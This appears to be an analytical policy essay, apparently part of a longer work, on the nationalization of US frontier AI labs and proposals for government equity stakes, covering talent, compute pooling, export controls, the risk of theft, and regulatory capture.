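The government can seize a lab's chips and use them, but the researchers can resign. California doesn't enforce agreements that stop people from joining a competitor, so they can move to another lab. Many of the most important researchers already have tens or hundreds of millions of dollars, which makes it hard to keep them with money. Those who stay can put in less effort.

Hiring good people isn't enough to make a good team. Meta hired top researchers from OpenAI and Google DeepMind with pay packages worth tens of millions of dollars, but in early 2026 jhallard still ranked Meta behind the leading American labs.

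The US nuclear weapons program lost tacit knowledge even though nobody had seized it. In the 2000s it needed to make more of a secret warhead material, code-named Fogbank, but it had kept few records and most of the people who knew the process had left. Engineers rebuilt the process, but the material came out wrong. They eventually discovered that the original had depended on an impurity whose importance nobody had noticed. State laboratories can have tacit knowledge too, but the state can't recover it by ordering someone to hand over the files.

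### An imagined takeover

The best-developed account of how a takeover might go wrong is a thought experiment in which jhallard starts from the Pentagon's real dispute with Anthropic and invents the rest.

The government first demands a model it already uses, without the contractual restrictions. It gets the model, but within three months competitors sell better ones, and within a year hobbyists may be running something as good at home. So it demands the newest model. This time the contract has no restrictions, but the model refuses some of the work. It won't help with tasks that might be part of an automated system for killing people, and it won't sort intercepted English-language emails, in case they belong to Americans. The company trained these refusals into the weights, so the government demands a retrained version and wins it after a court fight.

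The company delivers the retrained model, but it takes twice as long as usual. People have stopped working late and write memos to protect themselves instead of fixing things, though nobody has gone on strike. Then three or four senior researchers leave within a month, probably starting with those who work on making models behave as intended, since the order overrode their work. Their colleagues take over systems they don't understand, which slows projects unrelated to the government.

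Next, investors get nervous, even before the government has seized any chips. According to jhallard, the labs trade at about 25 times their revenue and have promised to spend billions or tens of billions of dollars on computing, on the assumption that they can keep raising money. Once investors think the state might take what makes a lab valuable, the lab raises less and may not be able to pay for the computing.

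The government can't let the company fail, because large cloud companies have invested in it and built data centers for it. The government guarantees the company's debts and asks for board seats, regular reports and more classified work in return. Employees without the right security clearance can't discuss some projects with colleagues who have it. Employees who came for the money leave as their shares lose value. Customers go elsewhere, so the company also loses the usage data that helped it train better models. The government ends up in control of a company that has fallen behind its competitors.

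In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, Schneier and Sanders (August 2026) propose that the government take over the two companies if investors lose faith in them. They see this as a chance to build AI around democratic values instead of profit.

Some of the other steps in the story are doubtful. Anthropic sold shares to the public in November despite a year of threats, which in the story are enough on their own to frighten investors. The story also assumes that the company is unwilling, but Aschenbrenner expects labs to join the Project more or less voluntarily, and in a war many researchers might be eager to help.

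The larger problem is that jhallard imagines the government pressuring one lab while its competitors stay free, so the researchers and customers who leave have somewhere to go. If the government took over every frontier lab at once, both would have fewer choices. Researchers could retire or move abroad, but there would be no independent American frontier lab for them to join. The scenario is therefore a stronger argument against coercing a single company than against the Project.

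When several labs compete, their results show which one has the best managers, so nobody has to know in advance. If a single project absorbed them all, the government would choose the managers. jhallard thinks officials would choose badly, because they can see benchmark scores, audits and a company's willingness to agree to terms, but not how fast a team is learning. This is Hayek's problem of local knowledge, which applies better to choosing managers than to training any one model.

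### Pay, talent and government software

The economist Tyler Cowen argues against nationalization in *How to Lose the AI Arms Race*, a column The Free Press published on March 15, 2026. According to TBPN Digest's summary, *How to lose the AI arms race* (2026), Cowen grants that AI has dangerous military uses and that the United States is in an arms race, but he thinks nationalizing the labs would make the country lose it. He argues that private companies built the strongest models, even in China, where the state controls far more of the economy. He adds that top researchers earn tens of millions of dollars and that governments have a poor record of scaling up advanced software. He also thinks slow procurement would ruin the companies that give America its lead.

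The Chinese example is probably the best of these points. China's government is well placed to direct AI development itself, yet it has mostly left the work to companies, which suggests that state direction is not the quickest way to a frontier model.

The argument that the state could not match researchers' pay is weaker than it looks. The Substack essayist solitonmaths puts frontier researchers' pay at roughly $1 million to more than $10 million a year, while a senior scientist on the top civil service grade at a national laboratory earns a little over $200,000. That gap would stop the government from hiring a team from scratch under its present rules. But Congress can change the rules, and a joint venture like the one Aschenbrenner describes could keep researchers on company payrolls. Their salaries are also small compared with the cost of the chips. Their shares would be harder to replace,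 because the value of those shares depends on the company having a future of its own.

The US government's software record is mixed. The FBI gave up on a new case-management system in 2005 after spending about $170 million, though a private contractor was building it. But the Pentagon paid for ARPANET, and the NSA wrote hacking tools good enough that other countries used them after they leaked. The government seems to do better when a small expert group has a clear technical aim than when a large agency buys a system for thousands of users.

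The builders of the atomic bomb could tell whether they had succeeded, solitonmaths argues, whereas an AI lab has to keep changing its product in response to competitors, users and new ideas. Labs release models every month or so, while government purchasing takes years. But solitonmaths concedes that a wartime mobilization could override the government's pay scale and purchasing rules, and supporters of the Project have such a mobilization in mind.

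In the closing passage quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The AI arms race* (2026), Cowen recommends careful military procurement of AI alongside fast private development. He adds that the biggest danger is that the government with the most powerful AI "becomes the bad guy itself," and gives the Vietnam War as an example of America acting badly. So even an efficiently run nationalized lab would worry him.

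### The order on foreign employees

In June 2026 the government briefly cut some researchers off from a model their own company had built. On June 12, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop any foreign national from using its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees, according to Kahn's Fortune report, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (2026). Under US export law, showing controlled technology to a foreigner in California can count as exporting it, which lawyers call a "deemed export." The law firm Greenberg Traurig described the order as the first known use of export controls of this kind.

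Anthropic said the order forced it to switch both models off for everyone. The government said it was worried about a way around Fable's safeguards against misuse in hacking. Anthropic called the flaw narrow and said other companies' models could do similar things.

The department withdrew the order on June 30. The letter, quoted in Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), also ended the license requirement for deemed exports. Fortune (2026) reported that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said officials had spent the time making sure Fable had "alignment" with American interests.

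Three months before the order, jhallard suggested that the government could use visas and clearances to push the many frontier lab employees who are on visas toward the companies it preferred. The order wasn't a takeover, but it is a real example of what jhallard imagined. solitonmaths writes that dozens of Anthropic's staff lost access within hours. These people use the newest model to write the code for the next one, so without it they lose working time as well as dignity.

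There is no public information on how much the order slowed Anthropic. The AI critic Gary Marcus predicted that it would persuade many Chinese-born researchers to go home, but it lasted only 18 days, too short to test his prediction. A secret government project would test it more severely, because American security clearances normally go only to citizens and the exclusion would last longer.

Governments can waive such rules when they need someone badly enough. Enrico Fermi was still an Italian citizen when he ran the first nuclear reactor for the Manhattan Project in 1942. Klaus Fuchs, another foreigner on the project, passed secrets about the bomb to the Soviet Union. A project would lose some of its best people if it excluded foreign researchers, but admitting them would carry some risk of theft. Private labs face the same choice, but a company can decide case by case without defending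 each decision to Congress.

### Research without ownership

The government can also use AI for research without running an AI lab. The Energy Department's Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched in November 2025, aims to speed up science with AI. The department has signed agreements with companies such as OpenAI, Google and Nvidia, but it owns none of them. *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research* (Stan, 2026) reports that federal agencies had committed more than $5 billion to the program by July 2026. The agencies chose 278 projects from more than 5,000 applications.

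This arrangement keeps officials away from the decisions they are worst placed to make. The companies decide how to build models, and the government decides which scientific problems to pay for. Politics can still affect which problems the government chooses. On the day the White House announced the money, its science adviser, Michael Kratsios, published a report that urged moving federal research funds away from universities and toward individual scientists. A market liberal might like that policy and still notice that one office could push for it across all of American science.

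The Genesis Mission, though, is meant to apply AI to research, not to address the security premise. It leaves the most dangerous models with the companies.

### The case for speed

Supporters of central direction have a good argument that a government project would be faster. Rival labs each train their own models on their own chips, repeat one another's experiments and hide their discoveries. A single project could share its chips, models and results.

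Epoch AI estimates that pooling the country's chips would give the largest project four or five times the computing power it would otherwise have, a gain of about a year. If the government also spent as large a share of GDP as the Apollo program did at its peak, about 0.8 percent or $244 billion a year, the gain would be about two years. By the end of 2027, the project could train a model with 10,000 times the computing used for GPT-4. The cluster would draw 7.4 gigawatts, more than New York City uses on average. Epoch thinks the government could supply the power by using its priority rights under the Defense Production Act, much as the Manhattan Project used its own priority rating.

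There may be more computing power to pool than this suggests. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* page reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used only 20 to 30 percent of the world's AI computing in 2025, though much of the rest was used for other work and some of it was in other countries.

Extra chips don't translate directly into better models. Epoch points out that before a very large training run, labs have to run a series of smaller experiments, which take time however many chips a lab has. A war over Taiwan, which might prompt the project, would also interrupt the chip supply. Private spending has grown a great deal since Epoch made its estimate in July 2025. Anthropic's computing commitments of roughly $800 billion equal more than three years of Apollo-level spending.

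Wartime precedents favor the state where engineers already know roughly what to build. When Japan cut off America's natural rubber in 1942, the government paid for synthetic rubber plants, companies ran them, and the companies shared their patents. Output rose from a few thousand tons in 1941 to more than 700,000 in 1944. The Manhattan Project is more impressive, because much of the science was new. It produced a working bomb about three years after becoming a large-scale effort, partly by paying for several methods of making bomb material at once, which shows that a government project doesn't have to rely on one idea. But the war had also brought the physicists to the project. solitonmaths argues that people who knew physics in the 1940s went to the government because the most important work was there, and in 2026 the most important AI work is at private labs.

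The pooling argument is therefore stronger the more AI progress depends on computing power rather than on people trying unusual ideas. Nobody knows how much each contributes. Labs spend huge sums on chips and pay individual researchers tens of millions of dollars, so they evidently think both matter.

A central project could offer a safety advantage as well as speed. In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) asks how to make such a project less dangerous, without taking a position on whether the government should have one. She sees one clear advantage in a single project, because it could set one standard for when to stop and would have no domestic competitor to tempt it into weakening that standard.

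She would let any member of the technical staff halt a training run, as any Toyota assembly worker can stop the line. Longer pauses would need approval from more senior people. Each major step, including the start of training and the first use of the model inside the project, would need a supermajority vote from a board of technical experts with legal authority from Congress. The staff would have to show that the step was safe. She doubts that anyone can yet do this for models much more advanced than today's, and concludes that pauses are likely to be necessary.

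A project that followed her advice would give up some of the speed it had gained from pooling. If it worked as fast as private companies but stopped for three months in a year, its average speed would be three quarters of theirs. The delay might be well worth it, but the project's leaders would still be racing China, and every pause would shorten their lead.

### A lead weighed against theft

The dispute over speed matters for security because a slow project could lose the lead it was supposed to protect. A simple calculation shows how the two risks trade off. Its numbers are invented except for the starting lead, which matches jhallard's estimate for early 2026.

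Suppose American companies are 7 months ahead of China and both sides advance at the same speed, so the lead stays at 7 months. If the government takes over and the project moves at 0.7 of private speed, the lead shrinks by 0.3 of a month every month. After a year it is 7 − 0.3 × 12 = 3.4 months.

The companies might be robbed, however. If the chance of that within the year is *p*, and a theft would wipe out their whole lead, their expected lead is 7 × (1 − *p*). Even if nobody ever robs the slower government project, its expected lead of 3.4 is better only when *p* is greater than 1 − 3.4/7, or about 51 percent.

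The answer changes a lot with the assumptions. All the speeds and chances of theft in this table are invented as well:

| Arrangement | Speed | Lead after 12 months without theft | Chance of theft | Expected lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private companies | 1.0 | 7.0 months | 30% | 4.9 months |
| Private companies, poor security | 1.0 | 7.0 months | 70% | 2.1 months |
| Slow state project, perfect security | 0.7 | 3.4 months | 0% | 3.4 months |
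| Slow state project, some leaks | 0.7 | 3.4 months | 20% | 2.7 months |
| Fast state project, perfect security | 1.2 | 9.4 months | 0% | 9.4 months |
| Companies under government guard | 0.9 | 5.8 months | 20% | 4.6 months |

The result reverses if the project moves faster than the companies. At 1.2 times private speed, it ends the year with a 9.4-month lead and does better than they do even if nothing is stolen from the companies. With a theft risk of about 25 percent, it would still match them. Pooling chips could also make up for a slow project's losses. Epoch expects pooling to gain a year, but even 4 months of real progress would more than offset the 3.6 months that the slow project loses.

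A state-run project working at 0.7 of private speed would lose its entire 7-month lead over China in just under two years, and would then fall behind even if nobody had stolen anything.

The assumption about theft also favors the government. A stolen model includes only the work done before the theft, and a thief who lacks the tacit knowledge to improve it may fall behind again. If theft erased only half the companies' lead, they would keep 3.5 months even if theft were certain, slightly more than the slow project keeps.

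An average can also hide what people care about. Someone who fears losing the lead altogether might prefer a sure 3.4 months to a gamble between 7 months and none, while someone who thinks a lead of less than six months is useless would take the gamble. The calculation leaves out command and proliferation, so a supporter of the Project could accept every number in it and still want the government in charge.

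### When models do the research

A month's lead is worth more than it used to be. METR (2026) found that the length of tasks AI could complete doubled about every 7 months between 2019 and 2025, so a 7-month lead meant models that could handle tasks twice as long. At the 3.6-month doubling time that Kinniment and colleagues measured, a 7-month lead means tasks nearly four times as long, and the slow project's 3.4 months would mean tasks slightly less than twice as long. These figures come largely from software tasks, so they are only a rough guide to military strength.

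Faster progress could also weaken the argument from tacit knowledge. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) report METR's guess that AI accounts for perhaps 80 percent of the recent acceleration at Anthropic. They now forecast that 2027 will probably bring an AI researcher that a company would prefer to the best human team without AI. The evidence behind METR's guess is unsettled, though, and METR acknowledges that much of what Anthropic showed it in confidence had several plausible interpretations. Newsroom America also reported that models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments in METR's latest tests, and choosing what to research next takes similar judgment.

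jhallard sees where this leads and admits that it undermines the rest of the essay. A lab that depends on 200 irreplaceable researchers breaks when the government squeezes it. A lab run by 15 executives and a great many AI systems is much more like an ordinary defense contractor, and the government knows how to deal with those. It could simply wait until the researchers no longer matter. jhallard calls this nationalization by patience and thinks it may be the most likely outcome in the long run.

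If AI systems can do the researchers' work, the security case for the Project gets stronger in two ways. The government could take over a lab without losing much speed, and a thief who copied the model's weights would also gain the ability to do the lab's research. Critics who object only that nationalization slows innovation would have little argument left. The objection about unchecked power would become more serious, because the government would no longer need researchers who could walk out in protest.

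## The 2026 proposals for government stakes in AI companies

A government can own shares in an AI company while leaving its researchers, managers and chips in place, which avoids most of the damage a takeover might do to a lab. In 2026 the idea appealed to Bernie Sanders, Donald Trump and Sam Altman. Critics of nationalization answered that part ownership would still compromise the government's judgment as a regulator and give officials a say in what AI tells people. The US government's existing stakes in Intel and US Steel provided some evidence for the debate.

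### The proposals and their terms

Sanders, a senator from Vermont who calls himself a democratic socialist, wants the public to own half of the largest AI companies. In a New York Times op-ed, *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, he argues that much of the wealth from AI belongs to everyone because the companies trained their models on generations of books, songs, journalism and computer code, mostly without asking or paying.

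Sen. Bernie Sanders introduced a bill on June 18, 2026. His office's *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* describes a one-time 50 percent tax that companies would pay in stock. The stock would go into a sovereign wealth fund, which is a government-owned investment fund. The president would nominate seven commissioners from a bipartisan list supplied by Congress, and the Senate would confirm them. The commissioners would vote the fund's shares to block decisions that hurt the public.

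Sanders estimates the fund at $7 trillion and suggests paying out 5 percent a year at first. That is $350 billion, or a little over $1,000 for each of about 340 million Americans. But for a half stake in the industry to be worth $7 trillion, the whole industry must be worth $14 trillion. OpenAI and Anthropic together come to about a sixth of that, even if Anthropic is worth the $1.4 trillion it hoped for, so most of the fund's value would have to come from other companies. Leddy explains in *Sanders calls for tax on ‘systemically important AI activity,’ payable in equity* that the tax would also cover data centers, computing infrastructure and advanced robotics, and would apply to any company with more than $200 million in receipts from these activities. A company with other businesses, such as Google, would have 90 days to separate its AI business from the rest.

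Trump's proposal is much vaguer. On June 5 he said the government might take stakes in leading AI companies and named OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, though Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (2026) reported that Anthropic was not taking part. Stan (2026) noted in *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%* that no legal mechanism existed for taking such stakes. Vice President JD Vance said Trump supported giving Americans a stake and spoke of "pre-distribution" instead of cash payments, according to Tom's Hardware's *Bernie Sanders files bill proposing 50% public ownership of US AI firms*.

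OpenAI had proposed its own version of a public wealth fund in April. On July 2 the Financial Times reported that the company had discussed giving the government 5 percent of its shares, and wanted every other leading American lab to do the same. NBC Palm Springs' *OpenAI Reportedly in Talks to Give Trump Administration 5% Stake* (2026) values OpenAI's stake at $42.6 billion. The model was the Alaska Permanent Fund, which invests the state's oil income and pays residents a yearly dividend. At the payout rate Sanders suggests, OpenAI's shares would pay each American about $6 a year.

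The Decoder reported that the talks had gone on for more than a year but were still "conceptual," and that the plan might need an act of Congress. A week later Altman said the reports contained "a lot of inaccuracies," according to Fortune (2026).

By early December, no AI lab had announced a deal to give the government shares, and Congress hadn't passed Sanders's bill. Trump was now talking about a stake in Nvidia, which designs most of the chips that AI labs use. White House officials said people should take the idea seriously, according to Primack (2026) in *USA Inc. could become Nvidia's next big shareholder*. The federal government had by then acquired stakes in 41 companies during Trump's second term, according to CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses*.

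| Stake | Size | Say in the company's decisions | State in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Steel | One special share, with no claim on profits | Veto over plant closures and some other decisions | Held, and used in 2025 |
| Intel | About 10 percent | Officially almost none | Held, with a shareholder lawsuit pending |
| OpenAI's reported offer | 5 percent of each leading lab | Not settled | No deal announced |
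| Sanders's bill | 50 percent | Voting shares, used to block or push decisions | Not passed |

### Intel and US Steel

The government got its Intel shares in August 2025 in return for $8.9 billion. *‘Rejection will have consequences’* (Stan, 2026) reports that the money came from grants Intel had already won. The stake is passive on paper. Ars Technica's *Intel details everything that could go wrong* quotes Intel's assurance that the government would have no board seat and would vote with the board, with limited exceptions.

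Intel shareholder Richard Paisner sued the company's directors in March 2026, accusing them of breaching their duties to the company (The D&O Diary, 2026). According to board papers made public in the case, a Commerce Department lawyer told Intel's finance chief not to mistake the government's offer for a negotiation. Directors were warned in the papers that "rejection will have consequences" and told to consider the "benefits of having a friend in this administration," including help with customers. The full meeting notes are still secret, and a judge will hear the case on December 10.

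These papers support the critics, though not quite in the way the critics usually argue. The government already had power over Intel before it owned shares, because it controlled the grants, and it used that power to get the shares. The remark about customers is more worrying for the rest of the industry, since a government that can steer buyers toward a company it partly owns can also steer them away from that company's rivals.

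Passive terms also leave room for influence. Before Intel sold new stock in August 2026, its chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, called Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, who approved, according to Semafor's *Lip-Bu Tan sought US blessing for Intel’s stock sale* (2026). Any chief executive might call the largest shareholder before such a sale, but Tan would have found it hard to ignore an objection from one that also grants subsidies and export licenses. In the deal's favor, Semafor puts taxpayers' return on the government's stake at 375 percent.

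The government has no claim on US Steel's profits but has considerable control over the company. When the Japanese company Nippon Steel bought US Steel in June 2025, the government demanded a "golden share," a single share that lets the president veto certain decisions, including some plant closures. Three months later, US Steel planned to stop processing steel at its plant in Granite City, Illinois, which had about 800 workers. Lutnick told the company that Trump would use the veto, and it dropped the plan. US Steel had already said it would keep paying the workers, so the main effect of the threat was to keep the plant operating.

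Anyone judging a government stake in an AI company should therefore consider the rights attached to it before its size. Porcaro's scheme for seizing Anthropic through two special shares also relies on the rights attached to the shares rather than the size of the stake.

### How ownership could close the market

Adam Thierer made the fullest market-liberal case against AI stakes in June 2026, in an essay for the R Street Institute called *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence*. He argues that any version of nationalization, hard or soft, replaces competition with political decisions. Other critics filled in some of the steps, and together the argument about capture runs like this:

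1. The government owns shares in a few leading AI companies. It also regulates them, buys from them, taxes them and investigates them.
2. Its shares are worth more when those companies face less competition.
3. Officials therefore have a reason to prefer rules that the existing companies can live with and newcomers can't.
4. Companies see this and put effort into pleasing officials that they would otherwise have put into pleasing customers.
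5. New companies without friends in government struggle to enter, and the industry ends up as a regulated monopoly.

If the government owns stakes in AI companies, its officials start out wanting much the same thing as the industry, whereas in Stigler's theory of capture an industry has to win officials over. Michael Bloomberg, who is not a libertarian, made a similar point in July, writing that stakes would turn a regulator into an investor and lead to "cronyism," as Fortune (2026) reported.

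The third step is the weak point because officials don't keep the dividends, so their motive has to be political. Primack notes that Trump regularly boasts about Intel's share price, so a president can care about a stake without earning anything from it. Voters might care too if the fund paid them, and the conflict of interest gets worse as the fund pays the public more. Nobody would change their vote over $6 a year, but many people might over $1,000, and then any rule that cut AI companies' profits would also cut a payment to every household.

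The government already profits from AI because it takes 21 percent of corporate profits in tax. But a newcomer pays the same rate as an established company, so the tax gives the Treasury no reason to prefer either. A fund that owns shares only in particular companies loses money when a newcomer takes their customers. Altman's plan to include every leading lab would reduce favoritism among those labs, but it wouldn't help a startup outside the fund, or people who would rather use an open-weight model, which anyone may download and run.

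The government's experience with General Motors suggests that the danger is real but limited. The Treasury took about 60 percent of GM, the largest American carmaker, in 2009. The American Action Forum overlooks this when it says that AI stakes would be the first direct federal stakes in an industry's most dominant firms, although GM was bankrupt at the time. The Obama administration promised to stay out of daily management and mostly did, but Representative Barney Frank persuaded the company to keep a warehouse in his Massachusetts district open for a while. When regulators were hard on Toyota over a safety recall in 2010, some people suspected them of helping GM. Nobody proved it, but the government wouldn't have faced the suspicion if it hadn't owned GM shares.

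The Treasury sold its last GM shares in December 2013, at a loss of more than $10 billion. Its large stake didn't ruin the car market, and it didn't become permanent as Higgs's ratchet might suggest. But the government was a reluctant owner that wanted to sell from the start, whereas the managers of a fund meant to pay dividends forever have no reason to sell.

### State-owned firms and the airline board

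Thierer takes his most direct evidence from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries that studies economic policy. The OECD finds that state-owned enterprises suffer from "undue hands-on and politically motivated ownership interference" and are vulnerable to use for patronage and personal enrichment. This evidence applies well to a commission that votes half of a company's shares but much less to a 5 percent holding, because the OECD is mostly describing companies that the state controls. In its guidelines, the OECD also warns of the opposite fault, in which the state is such a distant owner that managers run the company for themselves. It recommends separating the officials who manage the state's shares from the officials who regulate the company. Thierer would rather the state didn't own the companies at all, but he would need to show that this separation fails in practice.

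Thierer's other main source is the economist Alfred Kahn. In *The Economics of Regulation*, Kahn explained how a regulator comes to protect the companies it oversees even when no one is corrupt. A commission responsible for an industry's performance has to rely on someone to provide the service. It knows the existing companies and can instruct them, but it can't plan for competition. After some years, it equates those companies' health with the public interest.

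President Carter then put Kahn in charge of such an agency, the Civil Aeronautics Board, which controlled the routes airlines could fly between states and the fares they could charge. The board did not regulate airlines that flew only within California or Texas, and their fares were often about half what it allowed on similar routes. Kahn concluded that the board could not be reformed and worked with other Democrats to abolish it. Congress passed the law in 1978, and the board closed at the end of 1984.

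The board owned no airline shares, so its history is strong evidence about licenses and price controls but only indirect evidence about stakes. It shows that a regulator can come to protect existing companies even when it has no financial interest in them. Thierer could also have pointed out that Congress abolished the board, which decided whether the country needed another airline, but kept the Federal Aviation Administration, which checks whether aircraft and new airlines are safe. An AI regulator could likewise confine itself to safety. But if the government also owned shares in the existing labs, an official could reject a new lab as unneeded while claiming it was unsafe, and outsiders would have trouble telling the difference.

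### Influence over research and answers

When a government owns a stake in a steel company, officials can ask the company to keep a plant open. With a stake in an AI lab, they could ask for a change in research priorities, such as more chips for military work and fewer for studying how AI affects jobs. They could ask the lab to make its model refuse certain requests, or accept ones it now refuses. They might also want particular answers from the model, for instance on whether a war is going well or whether a vaccine is safe. A company can change such answers by training the model further or, much faster, by editing the written instructions the model receives before each conversation.

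These changes would be hard to detect. Workers and newspapers know whether a steel plant has closed, but a user who gets a slightly different answer about a war has no way of knowing that federal officials called the company the day before.

NetChoice's *The Siren Song of AI Nationalization* calls a stake "a backdoor remote control over the outputs" and predicts that officials will "jawbone" companies, or pressure them informally. NetChoice is a trade association funded by technology companies. Its members have included Google, Amazon and Meta, which could lose half of their AI businesses under Sanders's bill. This financial interest is a good reason to check NetChoice's claims, but not to dismiss them. NetChoice also objects to costly rules that would protect today's leading labs from startups, an objection that a lobbyist concerned only with its biggest members might have left out.

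Greg Lukianoff, who runs the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression, a free speech group, makes a broader warning in remarks that Thierer quotes. He says that a government monopoly on advanced AI, or a small group of companies with government backing, could distort "the production of knowledge itself." If historians, doctors and journalists all do their research with a few models, whoever shapes those models can affect what they find, whereas ordinary censorship suppresses findings that have already been made. The argument depends on there being only a few models, so it is at least as much about concentration as about the state.

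David Sacks, Trump's former AI czar, called Sanders's plan a "stupidity tax" (Ma, *Former AI czar calls Sanders' proposal for government equity a 'stupidity tax'*, 2026). He also warned that nationalization would speed up a "corporate-government fusion" and could leave America with a Chinese-style social credit system, which rewards and punishes citizens for their behavior. Hours later, Trump backed the idea of public stakes anyway (Fortune, 2026). Sacks's warning goes far beyond the proposals, since a fund could own 5 percent of OpenAI without getting any data on its users. His claim that the fusion had already begun is better supported. Tad DeHaven of the libertarian Cato Institute made that point more bluntly in *Trump Opened the Door for Sanders's Sovereign Wealth Fund* (2026), writing that Republican criticism of Sanders would ring hollow.

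Broadcasting provides the best evidence that officials would use such power over speech if they had it. Radio and television stations need a license from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC). Thierer says the FCC's chairman, Brendan Carr, has threatened to revoke licenses over coverage of the Iran war and jokes about Trump. In September 2025 Carr publicly attacked the late-night host Jimmy Kimmel over a monologue. Nexstar, which owned many ABC stations and needed the FCC to approve a merger, announced it would stop showing the program, and ABC suspended it the same day. After a public outcry, Kimmel returned within a week.

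However, the FCC owned no shares in ABC or Nexstar. Carr had influence because he could withhold things the companies needed. The government can already put this kind of pressure on AI companies through contracts, export permits and delays to new models, and it retaliated against Anthropic without owning any part of it. A stake would add to this pressure and give officials a more respectable excuse for applying it, because owners are expected to have views on how their company is run. That harm is real, but smaller than NetChoice suggests. Huddleston and DeHaven (2026) give a more complete answer in *AI Should Answer to Users, Not Washington*. They want Congress to reject the stakes and also to stop agencies from using regulation, purchasing, export controls or informal pressure to pick winners.

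### Companies that want the government as a shareholder

In the Competitive Enterprise Institute's *The Trump-Sanders plan to nationalize AI*, Clyde Wayne Crews charges that the AI industry is "helping to design" its own nationalization, which people usually imagine being forced on unwilling companies. His main evidence is OpenAI's paper *Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age*, which proposes public wealth funds, wage supports and portable benefits. He thinks the greatest danger is an AI that becomes "aligned with political power."

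The charge fits OpenAI well but Anthropic less well. Cappelletti and Kim (2026) reported that Altman sought a private meeting with Sanders, and that the two met just after the senator announced his 50 percent plan. Anthropic had also suggested national wealth funds with stakes in AI, but it stayed out of Trump's plan in June. Crews also weakens his case by treating every kind of redistribution as a step toward control, since a government that pays for wage supports out of general taxes gets no say in how anyone trains a model.

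Altman's stated reason for giving away shares is that the public should profit from AI. Zuckerman, in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suggests that the companies may also want insurance against regulation, Chinese competition and their own trouble making a profit. If a government stake saved OpenAI from a rule that would have cut the company's value by more than 5%, the remaining shareholders would come out ahead. Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) pointed out that the government would have a vested interest when deciding whether to limit the release of an OpenAI model.

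The White House had just made such a decision when it asked OpenAI to restrict its GPT-5.6 model to a small group of approved partners. News of the 5 percent offer came out only days later, as Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI mulling giving US gov't a 5% stake in the company* noted. If the talks had already lasted a year, the request can't have prompted them, though the timing looks bad. Thierer's general prediction doesn't depend on the offer being a bribe. In R Street Institute's *Statement on the Trump administration's proposed stake in OpenAI*, he expects companies to spend more time "currying favor with Uncle Sam," and they might do so simply because they can't be sure that it doesn't help.

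This shouldn't surprise market liberals, because Higgs and Stigler both described businesses that welcomed government control when it suited them. But it means that letting the companies decide isn't a sufficient answer to nationalization, since a large company might invite the government in and its smaller competitors would bear some of the harm.

### The replies from supporters

Supporters of a public fund can point out that Norway and Alaska have owned shares for decades without running the companies they invest in. Norway's fund, which is worth more than $2 trillion, votes at shareholder meetings and opposed Elon Musk's pay package at Tesla, but it doesn't control Tesla.

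Norway's and Alaska's funds differ from an AI fund, which would concentrate on one domestic industry whose value depends heavily on decisions in Washington. Norway's fund invests only abroad, so it owns no shares in the companies that Norway's government regulates, and it may not hold more than 10 percent of a listed company's voting shares. Alaska's fund spreads its money over thousands of investments. DeHaven adds, in Leddy's account, that Norway and Alaska financed their funds with income from resources their governments already owned or controlled, whereas Sanders would take shares from private owners.

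Sanders would answer that AI does use a public resource, namely everything people have written. A libertarian can reasonably reply that if AI companies used writers' work without permission, they owe compensation to those writers, not to the federal government, which didn't write the books. Every inventor also builds on common knowledge, and we don't normally conclude that the public owns half of the inventor's company. Sanders could say that no other industry has copied so much so directly. That may well be true, but it would still be a better argument for paying authors than for giving a commission a block of votes.

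The law could keep an AI fund passive by requiring it to hold nonvoting shares, leave investment decisions to independent managers and publish every contact between officials and the companies. Political pressure would still push it toward control. Weeks after the Intel deal, Senator Elizabeth Warren complained, in a letter that the Senate Banking Committee (2025) published, that Trump had handed over billions "with no meaningful strings attached." Her complaint is reasonable if you think public money should buy public benefits, but such demands turn a passive stake into an active one, because every group with a good cause will want the government to use its shares to advance that cause.

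Others on the left, including Schneier and Nathan Sanders and the journalist Spencer Ackerman, argue that private ownership of AI already serves only a few. They are right that ordinary people have little say. Anyone can now buy a share in Anthropic, but buyers get a claim on its profits and very little control.

The senator's remedy, however, would concentrate a great deal of power. Seven people would hold large blocks of votes in every major AI company at once, and one president could nominate most of them. The bipartisan list and Senate confirmation would help protect the commission's independence, but Congress also designed the Federal Trade Commission to be independent, and Trump fired two of its members in March 2025. A president whom the new commission's supporters distrust could end up staffing it. Under private ownership, a bad executive controls only one company, and its customers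 can leave.

They can also reply that private companies capture regulators too, as the airline board shows, so keeping the government out of ownership doesn't prevent capture. If AI companies are going to gain from favorable rules anyway, the public might as well own some of the gains. But a 5 percent stake is a poor bargain. Suppose weak competition costs customers an extra dollar, all of which becomes profit for the labs. The public fund would get five cents of it. Keeping the market open to new competitors would save customers the whole dollar, while even a 50 percent stake would return only half of it and give the public a reason to tolerate the high price.

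The objections therefore apply to different kinds of stake. Even a nonvoting stake gives the government some reason to protect the existing labs, and that reason grows with the dividend. Interference with a company's research or its models' answers is mainly a problem where officials have votes, board seats, a veto, or enough other power over the company to make a polite request hard to refuse. Officials have that kind of power over Intel, despite the passive terms of the government's stake. The argument that officials would choose the wrong technical methods applies to Sanders's commission but hardly at all to OpenAI's offer.

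### What a share of profits does for security

A revenue-sharing stake doesn't address the security premise. It gives no lab more chips or better researchers, so it doesn't add to America's lead over China. It doesn't stop spies from copying a model's weights or make AI harder for terrorists and rogue states to get. The same executives stay in command, with the same reasons to race one another. Aschenbrenner could accept or reject a 5 percent fund without changing his argument. For the same reason, refuting these proposals doesn't show whether private companies can be trusted with superintelligence.

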